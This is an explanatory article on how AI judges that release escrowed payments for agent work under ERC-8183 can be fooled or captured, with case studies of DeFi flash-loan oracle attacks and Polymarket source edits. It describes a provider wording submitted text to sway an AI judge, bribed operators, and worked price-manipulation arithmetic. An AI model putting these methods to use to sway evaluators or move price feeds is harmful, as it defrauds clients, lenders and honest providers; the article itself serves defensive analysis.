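# Manipulation risks when AI evaluators decide whether agent tasks were completed

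## How an agent's work is judged and paid for

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Some agents now hold digital wallets and hire other agents for research, data, computing or trading. The buyer and seller are often strangers, and the sums are mostly too small to justify a lawsuit. Several systems therefore lock up the buyer's money before the work starts and release it only once a third party declares the work done. That third party is often an AI model too, so anyone who can control or mislead it can also control whether the seller gets paid.

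### The parties to a job

Suppose a market-research firm wants the current price of 200 grocery products at 50 online shops, 10,000 prices in all, and offers $1,000 for the finished table. The client is the firm, or the purchasing agent acting for it, which commissions the task and funds the payment. The provider is the agent that collects the prices. The evaluator has the authority to accept the table, which releases the money to the provider, or reject it, which returns the money to the client.

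On a blockchain, the evaluator is just an account, which can have both an AI judge and an operator behind it. The AI judge is the model that reads the evidence and produces a verdict. The operator is the person or firm that runs the judge, chooses its model and prompt, and holds the cryptographic key used to sign the verdict. A dishonest operator can ignore an accurate judge and sign whatever verdict pays best, while an honest operator may still sign a wrong verdict if the judge is easy to fool.

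The 1,000 dollars sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to fixed rules. The money is in escrow, which means it is locked until a stated condition releases or refunds it. The contract can check a balance or a deadline, but it has no access to the spreadsheet of yoghurt prices or to the 50 shops. It needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside it. The evaluator is an oracle that reports only whether this job was done. Some designs also require the party reporting the fact to post a bond (or stake), money it can lose for a wrong or dishonest report.

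### The ERC-8183 lifecycle

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a common template for such jobs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. In the template, which is still a draft, a job is always in one of six states.

The client creates a job by writing a description, setting a deadline and naming the evaluator, a single address that stays the same for the life of the job. The job starts as Open. While it is Open, the client and provider agree on a price, and the client may still cancel. Once the client pays in the 1,000 dollars, the job becomes Funded and the client can no longer withdraw. The provider may then submit work, and the evaluator may reject the job even before the provider submits anything.

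To submit the work, the provider sends the contract a 32-byte reference to the table, typically a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and the job becomes Submitted. The contract does not guarantee that the evaluator ever opens the file. Only the evaluator can then accept or reject the work. If it accepts, the job becomes Completed and the contract pays the provider, less any fees. If it rejects, the job becomes Rejected and the client gets a full refund. If the deadline passes while the job is still Funded or Submitted, anyone may trigger a refund to the client, which makes the job Expired. A late acceptance still counts if nobody has triggered the refund yet. Completed, Rejected and Expired are final.

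Crapis and colleagues state in their security notes that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily", and that the draft has no dispute resolution or arbitration. They advise using reputation or staking for high-value jobs, but the draft requires neither.

The reputation half of that advice looks weak on present evidence. It refers to ERC-8004, a companion standard under which agents register an identity and collect feedback. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues gathered every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as coordinated fake identities. ERC-8004 also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which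 would be more useful to an evaluator than star ratings, but the researchers found no live deployment of it.

The money can also go back to the client because of a hook, an extra contract that the client may attach when creating a job. The hook runs before and after most steps and can block them. If it keeps failing, the job freezes until the deadline, and then the client gets a refund, which no hook can stop. Crapis and colleagues correctly describe this as a guarantee that funds never get stuck, but it also lets a hook chosen by the client prevent payment for work that the evaluator was ready to accept. Their reference code allows only hooks that an administrator has approved, though the draft makes a list of approved hooks optional.

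Commenters on the draft's public discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, disagreed about whether payment should wait for a verdict. One argued that payment should go through by default unless someone challenges it, since disputes ought to be rare in a healthy market. Another compared the draft with Alkahest, an existing escrow system in which an arbiter can change its decision and a provider can try again after a refusal. If a price table failed because of one mislabelled column, the provider could resubmit it under Alkahest, whereas under ERC-8183 the client would have to open and fund a new job.

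### The Virtuals protocol

The draft grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals, a platform on the Base blockchain where people create, trade and rent out AI agents. Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, describes four phases in the protocol. In the request phase, an agent proposes a task and the two sides verify each other's identity cryptographically. In negotiation, they agree on the price, the timetable and the criteria for success, and store a Proof of Agreement on the blockchain. In the transaction phase, a smart contract holds the payment in escrow while the provider works. In evaluation, an evaluator agent assesses the result before the payment is released. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, starts the same process at negotiation and counts the release of funds as a separate phase.

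Google Cloud's customer page *Virtuals Protocol* describes evaluation as the "final trust checkpoint", but much of the evaluation depends on the negotiation. If the grocery agreement asks only for "accurate prices", the judge has to decide whether a loyalty-card discount counts as the price. Mao and colleagues say the evaluator agent makes trade possible in work that has no single correct result, but note that it also gives attackers a new target to compromise.

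### Why a payment standard does not settle the question

Most public discussion of agent commerce concerns payment standards, which do a different job from evaluating work. The best known is x402, named after the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent asks a server for a resource, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, a token that tracks the dollar, and an intermediary relays it to the blockchain. The signature proves that the wallet's holder agreed to pay that sum to that recipient. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with whether a user really gave the agent permission to buy, and its stated questions include who is accountable when a purchase turns out to be fraudulent or mistaken.

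Neither standard includes a step for checking the work. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for decentralised agent economies, classes both, along with Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol, as authorising payment without establishing that the work matches what was ordered. The researchers also ran the x402 reference code under forced failures. With the default settings, the service did the work in both test cases but was not paid. When payment was taken up front, the buyer paid in both cases but received nothing.

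This hardly matters for a one-cent query, because a buyer who gets a bad answer loses a cent and goes elsewhere. But the payment standard needs an escrow and an evaluator on top when the purchase is the 1,000-dollar table. These layers can be combined. ERC-8183 has an optional extension for x402, and the second version of the Virtuals protocol settles payments through x402, according to the data provider Dune. There is still no standard way to prove delivery. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a September proposal to the internet's main standards body, starts from the complaint that each marketplace invents its own.

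### How much money is involved

Some networks already use ERC-8183. The infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported in April that BNB Chain had shipped the first working implementation before the standard was final. World Chain, a network built around proof that its users are human, adopted the draft in March, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. Evaluators have developed more slowly. In the *ERC-8183* thread, one team described an evaluator service that was still running on a test network, required no stake, and was awaiting an external audit.

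Reliable transaction volumes are harder to find. Virtuals reports unaudited totals of 1.77 million completed jobs and 470 million dollars of "agent GDP" as of February 2026. Vaughn (2026), in *The Machine as Buyer*, an article on a site whose bylines appear to belong to AI writers, points out that nobody outside the company can tell how many of those jobs were real trade, and that a monthly incentive programme of 1 million dollars makes it profitable to simulate commerce. According to Mao and colleagues, the proposers of ERC-8183 cited an unaudited figure of over 3 million dollars in agent-to-agent transactions on Virtuals without any escrow or verification. The two dollar totals differ by a factor of more than 150, presumably because they count different things.

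The x402 totals, at least, have an independent check. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) gave an unaudited figure of 75 million transactions worth 24 million dollars in a recent 30-day period. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted every x402 payment they could identify on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth 44.1 million dollars, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of these payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service they could name, although up to 20.3 million dollars might be genuine. These are mostly payments per request with no evaluator involved, so they are weak evidence of how many jobs like the grocery table exist. However, the large share of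 payments within loops and linked wallets is a good reason to distrust raw counts, including the count of 1.77 million jobs.

### Two kinds of task and two kinds of error

Sun and colleagues separate objective tasks, which have an acceptance test that a program can run, from subjective tasks, which need judgement. Sorting a list is objective because a program can confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the original items. The grocery job mixes the two. A program can confirm that the table has 10,000 rows, that no price is blank and that every date falls in the right week. Deciding whether a 450-gram jar in one shop is "the same product" as a 500-gram jar in another takes judgement. Checking whether the provider visited the shops or made up plausible numbers requires evidence from outside the table.

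People who run agent job markets report that most of the effort goes into judging the work. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a post about running such a market for several months, estimates that a compliant contract takes a weekend to build, while the evaluator took months. That market ended up with three kinds of evaluator: fixed rules, an AI coordinator, and a fallback that needs several people's signatures.

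An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. False acceptance is paying for work that fails the terms, and false rejection is refusing to pay for work that meets them. Guarding against one does not guard against the other, even on tasks that a program can check. Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on jobs whose correct answer was the fingerprint of a document, under conditions that included dishonest and silent evaluators. An evaluator free to decide as it liked paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. Forcing the verdict to follow an automatic check stopped all 12 bad payments but still left 8 good submissions unpaid, because the operator had to start the check and sometimes did not. Only when the provider could start it too did all 16 get paid. (The cases were chosen to expose failures, so the counts are not estimates of how often such things happen.)

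When work is subjective, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Sun and colleagues gave AI judges 120 answers to user requests, which people had already rated for helpfulness from zero to four. The 48 answers rated three or higher counted as good, and the other 72 as bad. The table shows the results for four Qwen models. The last column is calculated from those results for a 1,000-dollar job.

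| AI judge | Bad answers accepted (of 72) | Good answers not accepted (of 48) | Highest cost at which honest work still pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | $125 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | $257 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | $340 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | $257 |

Let *P* be the payment, *a* the chance that the judge accepts bad work, *r* the chance that it rejects good work, and *c* the cost of doing the job properly. An honest provider expects to earn (1 − *r*)*P* − *c*, and a provider who submits bad work that cost nothing to produce expects *aP*. Honesty therefore pays better only when *c* is below (1 − *r* − *a*)*P*. For the 9B model this limit is 340 dollars, so if collecting 10,000 real prices costs 400 dollars, making them up pays better. The judge that accepts the least bad work does not have the highest limit, because it rejects so much good work.

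These numbers should not be generalized far. Three of the four models are very small by current standards, rating helpfulness is different from judging whether a contract was fulfilled, and the calculation leaves out reputation and repeat business. The formula does not depend on any of these limitations, and *a* and *r* would be smaller for stronger judges.

A provider also goes unpaid when the judge gives no usable verdict. In the same experiment, GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit before deciding. Sun and colleagues then passed all the judges' decisions through the escrow. Of 1,920 settlements, 232 ended in a refund at the deadline because there was no usable verdict. Reading the judges' output more leniently recovered verdicts in 91 of these cases, 67 of which were approvals.

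### Who gains from each error

The provider gains most obviously from a false acceptance, since it would receive 1,000 dollars for a table of invented prices. The evaluator and the platform may gain too, because in the reference code for ERC-8183 they collect fees only on completed jobs. If each fee is 1%, the evaluator's operator earns 10 dollars for accepting the work and nothing for rejecting it, which creates a small incentive to accept even without a bribe. The evaluator service on the test network has since moved to a fixed fee per evaluation, so the fee no longer depends on the size of the job. The change also removes the bias if the operator collects the fee on rejections. A provider could also secretly run the evaluation service itself, because the contract records the evaluator's address but not who owns it.

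A false rejection benefits the client, who gets the 1,000 dollars back and also keeps the prices if the provider has already delivered the file. Silence from the evaluator has the same effect. A rival provider may also benefit from a rejection, because Crapis and colleagues recommend that job outcomes count towards a provider's reputation, which a rejection can damage.

The clearest conflict of interest arises when the client is also the evaluator, which the draft expressly allows. This arrangement is quick and cheap, it keeps the work private, and a client who buys every week from the same provider has little to gain by cheating. But Crapis and colleagues justify having a single evaluator by saying that it prevents the client from taking the money back once work has begun, and this protection disappears when the client holds both roles. Such a client can look at the work, reject it, keep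 it and collect the refund, risking only a reputation that costs pennies to rebuild. A provider's main safeguard is to check the evaluator's address before starting and refuse the job if it belongs to the client.

### Where an attacker can reach the decision

Someone who wants a wrong verdict on the grocery table can target the evidence, the AI model or the operator. The evidence is the easiest target for a dishonest provider, who prepares the file and may be able to influence which part of it the judge sees. The provider also writes text that the AI judge reads, and can word it to sway the verdict. An attacker can leave the evidence and the model alone and instead bribe one of the operator's employees or steal a key, which is enough to put a valid signature on a false verdict.

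Spreading the decision over several judges, paid jurors or the holders of a platform's token removes that single key, but lets attackers buy or borrow voting power instead. An appeal can correct a bad verdict if whoever hears it is harder to capture than the original evaluator. It must also start before the contract pays out and be cheap enough to be worth bringing in a dispute over 1,000 dollars.

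## How price feeds were distorted with borrowed money

In decentralised finance (DeFi), smart contracts on blockchains do the work of banks and exchanges. Lending programs there have relied for years on oracles to report prices. The attacks described below show how someone can profit from a false reading, in these cases by moving a price before a contract read it.

### Why a pool's price is cheap to move

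A lending contract holds deposits and lends them to anyone who puts up another asset as collateral. Because anonymous borrowers cannot be sued, the contract requires collateral worth more than the loan. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes platforms that require collateral worth between 125% and 150% of the loan. The contract gets the value of the collateral from a price oracle. If the reported price is inflated enough, the contract lends more than the collateral is worth, and the borrower profits by keeping the loan and abandoning the collateral.

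The simplest oracle reads the current price from a trading pool on the same blockchain. A pool holds two assets, and traders swap one for the other directly with the pool. Many pools follow the rule *x·y = k*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two assets and *k* stays constant during a trade, ignoring fees. The price of the first asset, in units of the second, is *y/x*.

A pool that holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and $2,000,000 prices ETH at $2,000. If a buyer pays in another $2,000,000, the dollar side doubles, so the ETH side must halve to keep their product, *k*, the same. The buyer receives 500 ETH. The pool now holds 500 ETH and $4,000,000, which puts its ETH price at $8,000, while ETH still trades at $2,000 everywhere else.

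The buyer has paid $2,000,000 for 500 ETH worth $1,000,000. But a lending contract that takes its price from the pool at this moment values that ETH at $4,000,000 and, at 125% collateral, lends $3,200,000 against it. If the borrower never repays, the borrower gains $1,200,000 and the lenders lose $2,200,000.

*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) gives the general formulas. To multiply the price by *r* in a pool that holds *y* dollars, a buyer must spend *y*(√*r* − 1) and loses *y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2), measured at the outside price. With *r* = 4 and *y* = $2,000,000, these give the $2,000,000 purchase and the $1,000,000 loss above. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) had already derived the same cost for the best-known exchange of this kind. Both amounts are proportional to *y*, so moving the price by the same factor in a pool ten times as deep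 costs ten times as much.

Shallow pools are therefore easier to manipulate. In a simulation for *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), a trade of 50 ETH lowered the price by 55.56%, to $888.89. By the formula above, that pool held only about 100 ETH before the trade.

### What a flash loan changes

The purchase in the example requires $2,000,000. Few attackers have that much, but they can borrow it with a flash loan, an uncollateralised loan that the borrower must take out and repay within one blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many trades and loans, and the blockchain carries out either all of them or none. If the borrower cannot repay at the end, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and has no reason to ask who the borrower is.

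*Flashot* (2021) points out that a borrower can take everything in the lending pool. The largest pool, run by the lending platform Aave, held more than $1 billion in September 2020, according to Qin and colleagues. Aave charged 0.09%, or $1,800 on a $2,000,000 loan.

The all-or-nothing rule also limits the attacker's loss to the transaction fee if the trade fails to make money. That fee was $119 in one of the attacks below. Nobody else can trade in the middle of a transaction, so no one can correct the price before the lending contract reads it. The attacker can also work out the result in advance. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that found the most profitable trade sizes for two real attacks in less than 13 milliseconds on average. By its calculation, the second attacker could have made $1.1 million instead of about $635,000.

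Most of the 5,616 flash loans that the researchers found on Aave between January and September 2020 were used for ordinary purposes, either arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive) or the forced sale of collateral behind failing loans. Also, if flash loans were banned, anyone with enough money of their own could still exploit the bad price feeds, as happened to two of the four victims below.

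### Attacks on four platforms between 2020 and 2022

bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money, suffered two attacks in February 2020. In the first, an attacker with a flash loan of 10,000 ETH got bZx to buy bitcoin-backed tokens at about three times the market price. The lenders lost roughly 2,331 ETH. Qin and colleagues found that bZx's code already contained a check that would have stopped the trade, but did not invoke it properly.

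The second attack, three days later, was a true oracle attack. bZx took its price for sUSD, a dollar stablecoin, from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and bought enough sUSD on both exchanges to raise its price there to about two and a half times its real value. Lenders lost about 2,700 ETH. Using a second exchange gave little protection because both markets were thin enough to move in the same transaction. bZx then began using Chainlink, a network whose independent operators report prices gathered from many exchanges.

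Harvest Finance, which invested its users' deposits in other DeFi platforms, lost $24 million to a flash-loan attack on 26 October 2020, according to the incident table in *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022). Harvest valued deposits at the current prices in a pool on Curve, an exchange for stablecoins. By moving those prices, the attacker could buy into the fund too cheaply and withdraw at too high a value. Harvest's developers later proposed forcing deposits and withdrawals into separate transactions, so that one flash loan could not be used for both.

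Inverse Finance, a lending platform, lost about $15.6 million in April 2022 even though its price feed averaged prices over time. The feed tracked the platform's own token on a single exchange. *ACon²* (2022), a paper on combining price sources, attributes the loss mainly to an averaging window that was too short, and notes that Chainlink had no feed for such a minor token. The attacker used ordinary capital instead of a flash loan because the false price had to last longer than a single transaction. Inverse paused borrowing, but two months later it lost money again in a flash loan attack on a different feed.

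The largest of the four losses was at Mango Markets in October 2022, again without a flash loan. Mango took the price of its token, MNGO, from several exchanges, but it traded thinly on all of them. Avraham Eisenberg drove the price up, partly by trading with himself, and borrowed about $110 million against the inflated position. Mango's operators paused the platform, and Eisenberg later returned $67 million in a settlement with the token holders' organisation that governed it, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

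### The Mango case in court

Eisenberg called the trades a legal strategy, but in 2024 a jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He found that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and had not proved a material false statement.

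Much of the judge's reasoning on wire fraud relied on Mango's lack of written rules. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing "borrow" committed a user to repay. Because the platform measured the collateral itself, Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". Prosecutors have appealed, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argue that the plain English meaning of borrowing includes repaying, and that Mango's user guide spelled out the obligation. The May 2025 decision is the latest reported ruling.

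A provider who invents grocery prices is in a weaker legal position than Eisenberg, at least on this reasoning, because the job has a written description and delivering the table amounts to stating that the provider collected the prices in it. But few clients will sue over $1,000, so the escrow itself has to prevent most of these losses.

### Losses since then

The same weaknesses were still causing losses years later. *Root Cause of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (2025), a survey of incidents and research, lists reliance on a single exchange, thinly traded assets, and prices that an attacker can move within one transaction.

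*Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) lists 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026 that caused $524 million in losses, an average of about $1.9 million each. The count includes attacks on any economic quantity that a contract reads, not only price. Smart-contract incidents of every kind cost about $611 million in 2025 alone.

These totals are rough. The seven flash-loan attacks listed in *Security Analysis of DeFi* add up to $647 million. One of them, the $182 million attack on Beanstalk, used the borrowed money to buy votes. The other six add up to $465 million, nearly as much as all 276 attacks in the larger collection, so the two sources must differ in which attacks they include or how they value stolen tokens.

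### Averaging over time

The most common fix is a time-weighted average price. The pool keeps a running total of its price multiplied by the number of seconds that price lasted. To get the average, the oracle subtracts an earlier total from the current one and divides by the number of seconds between them.

Suppose the false price of $8,000 lasts for 12 seconds, the interval at which Ethereum adds a block of transactions. In a 30-minute window, the price is $2,000 for 1,788 seconds and $8,000 for 12, so the average rises only to $2,040. A flash loan cannot finance even this if the average uses only the price at the end of each block, because the borrower has to repay before then.

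A longer window dilutes a false price more but takes longer to reflect a real change. The table compares the one-block attack with a real, lasting fall from $2,000 to $1,000.

| Averaging window | Reading after one block at $8,000 | Reading five minutes after a real fall to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $3,200 | $1,000 |
| 5 minutes | $2,240 | $1,000 |
| 30 minutes | $2,040 | $1,833 |
| 24 hours | $2,001 | $1,997 |

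With the 24-hour window, a lending contract would still price ETH at almost $2,000 after the market price had halved to $1,000. Anyone could then buy ETH at $1,000 and borrow against it as if it were worth almost $2,000, without manipulating anything.

An attacker can also raise the price further for a shorter time. Raising the 30-minute average to $4,000 would take 50 blocks at $8,000. If other traders restored the price after each block, the attacker would lose about $1 million per block, or $50 million in all. By the formula given earlier, a single block at $302,000 would produce the same average for about $21 million. The single block is cheaper because, as Müller and colleagues show, each further rise costs less once the price has tripled. Later versions of Uniswap average the logarithm of the price, which reduces the effect of such extreme prices.

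Both estimates assume that other traders are free to respond. *ACon²* cites research showing that manipulators can lower the cost by colluding with miners, who at the time chose which transactions went into each block and so could keep out trades that would correct the price.

### Medians, deeper markets and delays

An oracle can also take the median price across several pools, so that one extreme price has no effect. The protection depends on how the oracle weights the pools. If three pools have dollar sides of $2,000,000, $200,000 and $200,000 and count equally, an attacker can quadruple the median by moving only the two small ones, at a loss of $200,000. Weighting the pools by depth forces the attacker to move the large one, which raises the loss to $1,000,000.

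Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by depth maximizes the cost of manipulating a median, whatever the size of the distortion. Their proof treats the pools as separate markets. If traders instantly evened out prices across all three, only the combined depth would matter, not the choice between median and average. That helps explain the losses at bZx and Mango, where adding exchanges did not add much depth.

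Deeper markets make a token's price more expensive to manipulate, but a lending platform cannot create them at will. The people who supply a pool's assets can usually withdraw them, and a new token may never attract much trading. The safest response to a thin market may be to refuse the token as collateral or to cap how much anyone can borrow against it.

A delay between reading a price and acting on it defeats an attack that has to finish in one transaction. It also gives people time to notice a false price, but this helps only if someone is watching and can stop the payment. Some designs automate the stop. In the 2026 simulation of the 50-ETH trade, the oracle suspended its feed whenever the pool price strayed too far from the time average. However, a real crash also triggers the suspension, just when lenders most need a current price. Emergency stops can also fail completely, as at Seneca,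 a DeFi protocol in the 2025 survey, where nobody could pause the contract during the attack because its pause function could not be called from outside.

### What carries over to judging agent work

Some agent jobs have this problem. Suppose a trading agent earns its fee if the client's portfolio is worth a certain amount at noon, and the evaluator values the portfolio using the price in one thin pool. The agent can then earn the fee by moving that price just before noon. Using a time-averaged price from deeper markets would help the evaluator, just as it helps a lender.

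Verdicts on other work should also not rest on one source that an interested party can change during the decision period. An evaluator that checks the grocery table against a single price-comparison site breaks this rule if the provider can submit corrections to that site. A second site helps only if it gathers its own prices. Likewise, three AI judges that all read the same file from the provider have only one source of evidence.

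Müller and colleagues suggest that producing a false reading in a price feed should cost far more than the most anyone could gain from it. The same test works for evaluators, where the gain can be much larger than the fee for one job. If 5,000 jobs at $1,000 each depend on the same comparison site, corrupting it could be worth up to $5 million.

A flash-loan attacker loses little on a failed attempt and can try again. Under ERC-8183, by contrast, a rejection is final, so a provider caught with invented prices loses the job. An escrow that allows resubmission, as Alkahest does, gives a dishonest provider more chances to win the judge's approval.

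### Where the comparison fails

The price defences depend on traders who profit from correcting a false price. When the pool prices ETH at $8,000, anyone can buy 500 ETH elsewhere for $1,000,000 and sell them to the pool for $2,000,000, which brings the price back to $2,000. Because of these trades, a false price is expensive to maintain and averaging works.

A table of 10,000 grocery prices made for one client has no market to correct it, because nobody can make money by trading against a wrong yoghurt price. The provider can leave the table wrong at no cost, and an evaluator that reads it every 12 seconds for half an hour will read the same invented numbers 150 times. Taking a median does not help much either, because there is only one table, and the client would have to pay for the work three times to get three.

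Waiting can even help the cheat. A market price tends to return to its true level after an attack, but shops change their prices, so after a week or two it may be impossible to tell whether a price in the table was ever real.

The escrow therefore has to pay for the correction that a market would supply by itself. If collecting the prices costs $400, a stranger who collects them again and finds that the provider made them up loses $400 unless the contract offers a reward. The client has a reason to check even without a reward, but also gains from a false rejection, so the evaluator cannot take the client's word for the result.

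## Whether the judge sees the work that was delivered

An evaluator may correctly judge a file that isn't the one the provider delivered. The $1,000 goes to the right party only if four things match: the table the provider made, the record of it on the blockchain, the copy the evaluator opens, and the verdict the contract uses to decide whom to pay.

### From the file to the judge

A hash works as a file's fingerprint, so changing even one price in the table produces a different hash. If the judge hashes the copy it downloaded and gets the same hash that the provider sent to the contract, that copy is identical to the file the provider hashed.

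A matching hash does not show that the prices are real, since a table of invented prices has a hash too. Sun and colleagues retrieved 223 documents of feedback that agents left under ERC-8004, and 198 matched the hashes on the blockchain. One of those 198 still named the wrong blockchain for the payment it described. None of the 219 documents they could read identified a job in any of the fields they searched.

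The record can also be too weak, because the reference that ERC-8183 requires need not be a hash of the contents. If the provider records the hash of a web address, the file at that address can change without altering the hash. Sun and colleagues point out that the same reference and approval could then accompany either good or bad work, so nobody could tell from the blockchain alone whether the approval was wrong. Two developers on the public thread for Crapis and colleagues' draft reached a similar conclusion and independently built systems that store both a pointer to the content and its hash. One of them has raised the combination for the next version of the standard.

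Even a proper hash helps only if it is compared with the file under review. *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, a 2026 review by the security firm CertiK of code for ERC-8183 and related standards, describes a contract that passes web-scraping jobs to an AI judge. The contract accepted whatever web address came with the evaluation request and did not check it against the deliverable on record, so the judge could rule on material the provider had never submitted. The fix is to add that check and reject any request that fails it. CertiK does not say whether the contract's developers have done so.

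The comparison has to cover the page's contents as well as its address. Since the contract cannot open a web page, the operator must hash whatever the judge downloads. This is difficult with live pages because a new advert or timestamp changes the hash. The provider can submit a saved copy instead, but then the judge needs another way to confirm that the site showed those prices.

Evaluators also differ in how much of the file they check. One developer on the thread for Crapis and colleagues' draft runs an evaluator that downloads the file and compares it with the client's specified format, which would catch a missing column but not an invented price. SENTINEL, a small evaluation service for ERC-8183 jobs, does not check the file at all. According to its specification, the verdict covers the provider's history of payment and delivery, not whether the work is correct.

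### When the named source is wrong or late

To check the prices, the judge must also look at a source outside the file, such as the shops' own pages. That source may be wrong even if the judge reads the right page. Two examples from November 2025 come from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on future events and each contract names the source that decides who wins.

One contract was a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November. The outcome depended on an online map of the front line by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. On 15 November the map showed a false Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Bettors had put $1.3 million into the contract, and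 the winners stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", but dated it to the night of 15–16 November in US Eastern time, later than 404 Media did. ISW did not say who made the edit or why. It soon removed one researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher. These events do not prove that anyone edited the map to win a bet.

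The other contract, on when the US government shutdown would end, drew $30 million in trading over four days. President Trump signed the funding bill about two and a half hours before midnight on 12 November, and the odds on that date had reached 97%. But the winning date was the day the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the shutdown was over. OPM updated its website on 13 November, so bets on the 12th lost, as Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025) reported in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*.

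There is no sign that anyone tampered with the OPM page, and whether it was late depends on which date is in question. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on a venture investor's site, the political economist Andrew Hall blames a website administrator's delay. That is fair if the shutdown ended when Trump signed the bill. But Morgan Lewis' *US Government Reopens* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives 13 November as the day the government reopened. The contract was about the date of the announcement, which OPM was unlikely to get wrong.

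Tampering and lateness need different remedies. If Polymarket had waited until the next morning to pay, it would have used the corrected map. Comparing the map with a rival's might also have exposed the edit. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several war contracts named a second map, but only for use when ISW's was unavailable, which does not help when ISW's map is online and wrong. ISW now marks its map while edits are under way and again when they are final, although it objects to any use of the map for betting.

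Waiting would not have changed the shutdown result. The contract would have needed a different test, such as the date the bill became law, with OPM's page used only as evidence. The grocery agreement should likewise state the time to which each price refers. If a shop lowers its yoghurt price on Tuesday, an accurate price from Monday will no longer match the shop's page.

A hash would not have helped in either case, because it would only have confirmed that the judge read the page as it appeared at the time. Replacing the judge would not have helped either. Hall proposes locking in an AI model and its prompt on the blockchain before betting starts, and argues that corrupting the model's sources would be harder than editing a map. But if the prompt tells the model to rely on one map, an attacker only needs to edit that map. Hall accepts that smaller sources are vulnerable and recommends using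 several.

### Sound and complete receipts

Even when the judge has read the right file and a reliable source, payment still has to depend on the verdict. Sun and colleagues call the ideal link between the two a receipt, which records the decision to accept the work and includes evidence tied to the task, the file and the agreed test.

A receipt system is sound if it puts a known limit on accepting work that fails the test, either as a maximum error rate or as a minimum cost of cheating. It is complete if an honest provider whose work passes can get a receipt within the job's deadline and budget. A system needs both properties, because one that rejects everything is sound but would leave honest providers unpaid.

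The researchers rated 12 systems and standards on both properties, and none had full support for either.

| Systems | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A402, OKX's Agent Payments Protocol, Bittensor, Olas | Restricted | Restricted |
| ERC-8183, Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol | Restricted | Unsupported |
| ERC-8004 | Restricted | Not applicable |
| Fetch.ai, SingularityNET | Unsupported | Unsupported |
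| Google's AP2, x402, Machine Payments Protocol | Unsupported | Not applicable |

"Restricted" means the system supports only part of the property or relies on extra assumptions. For example, A402, a research prototype, depends on secure hardware, and Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services, depends on honest scoring by people with stakes. Such assumptions may be acceptable for a particular job. ERC-8183 and the Virtuals protocol fail on completeness because a provider cannot get its work accepted if the evaluator stays silent. The payment standards in the last row are not designed to arrange acceptance.

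### Evidence that the payment ignores

A system can produce good evidence and then fail to use it. To study this, Sun and colleagues simulated a job that pays 10 units for sorting a list, and a subjective version in which they assigned the verdicts themselves. They built eight workflows, which differed in whether payment needed only an authorisation or also a receipt, whether the task was objective or subjective, and whether judging and payment happened in one system or two. They tested each workflow under 15 conditions, such as an evaluator that doesn't respond or a receipt for a different task, and ran each condition with seven sets of repairs (one of which had no repairs), for a total of 840 runs.

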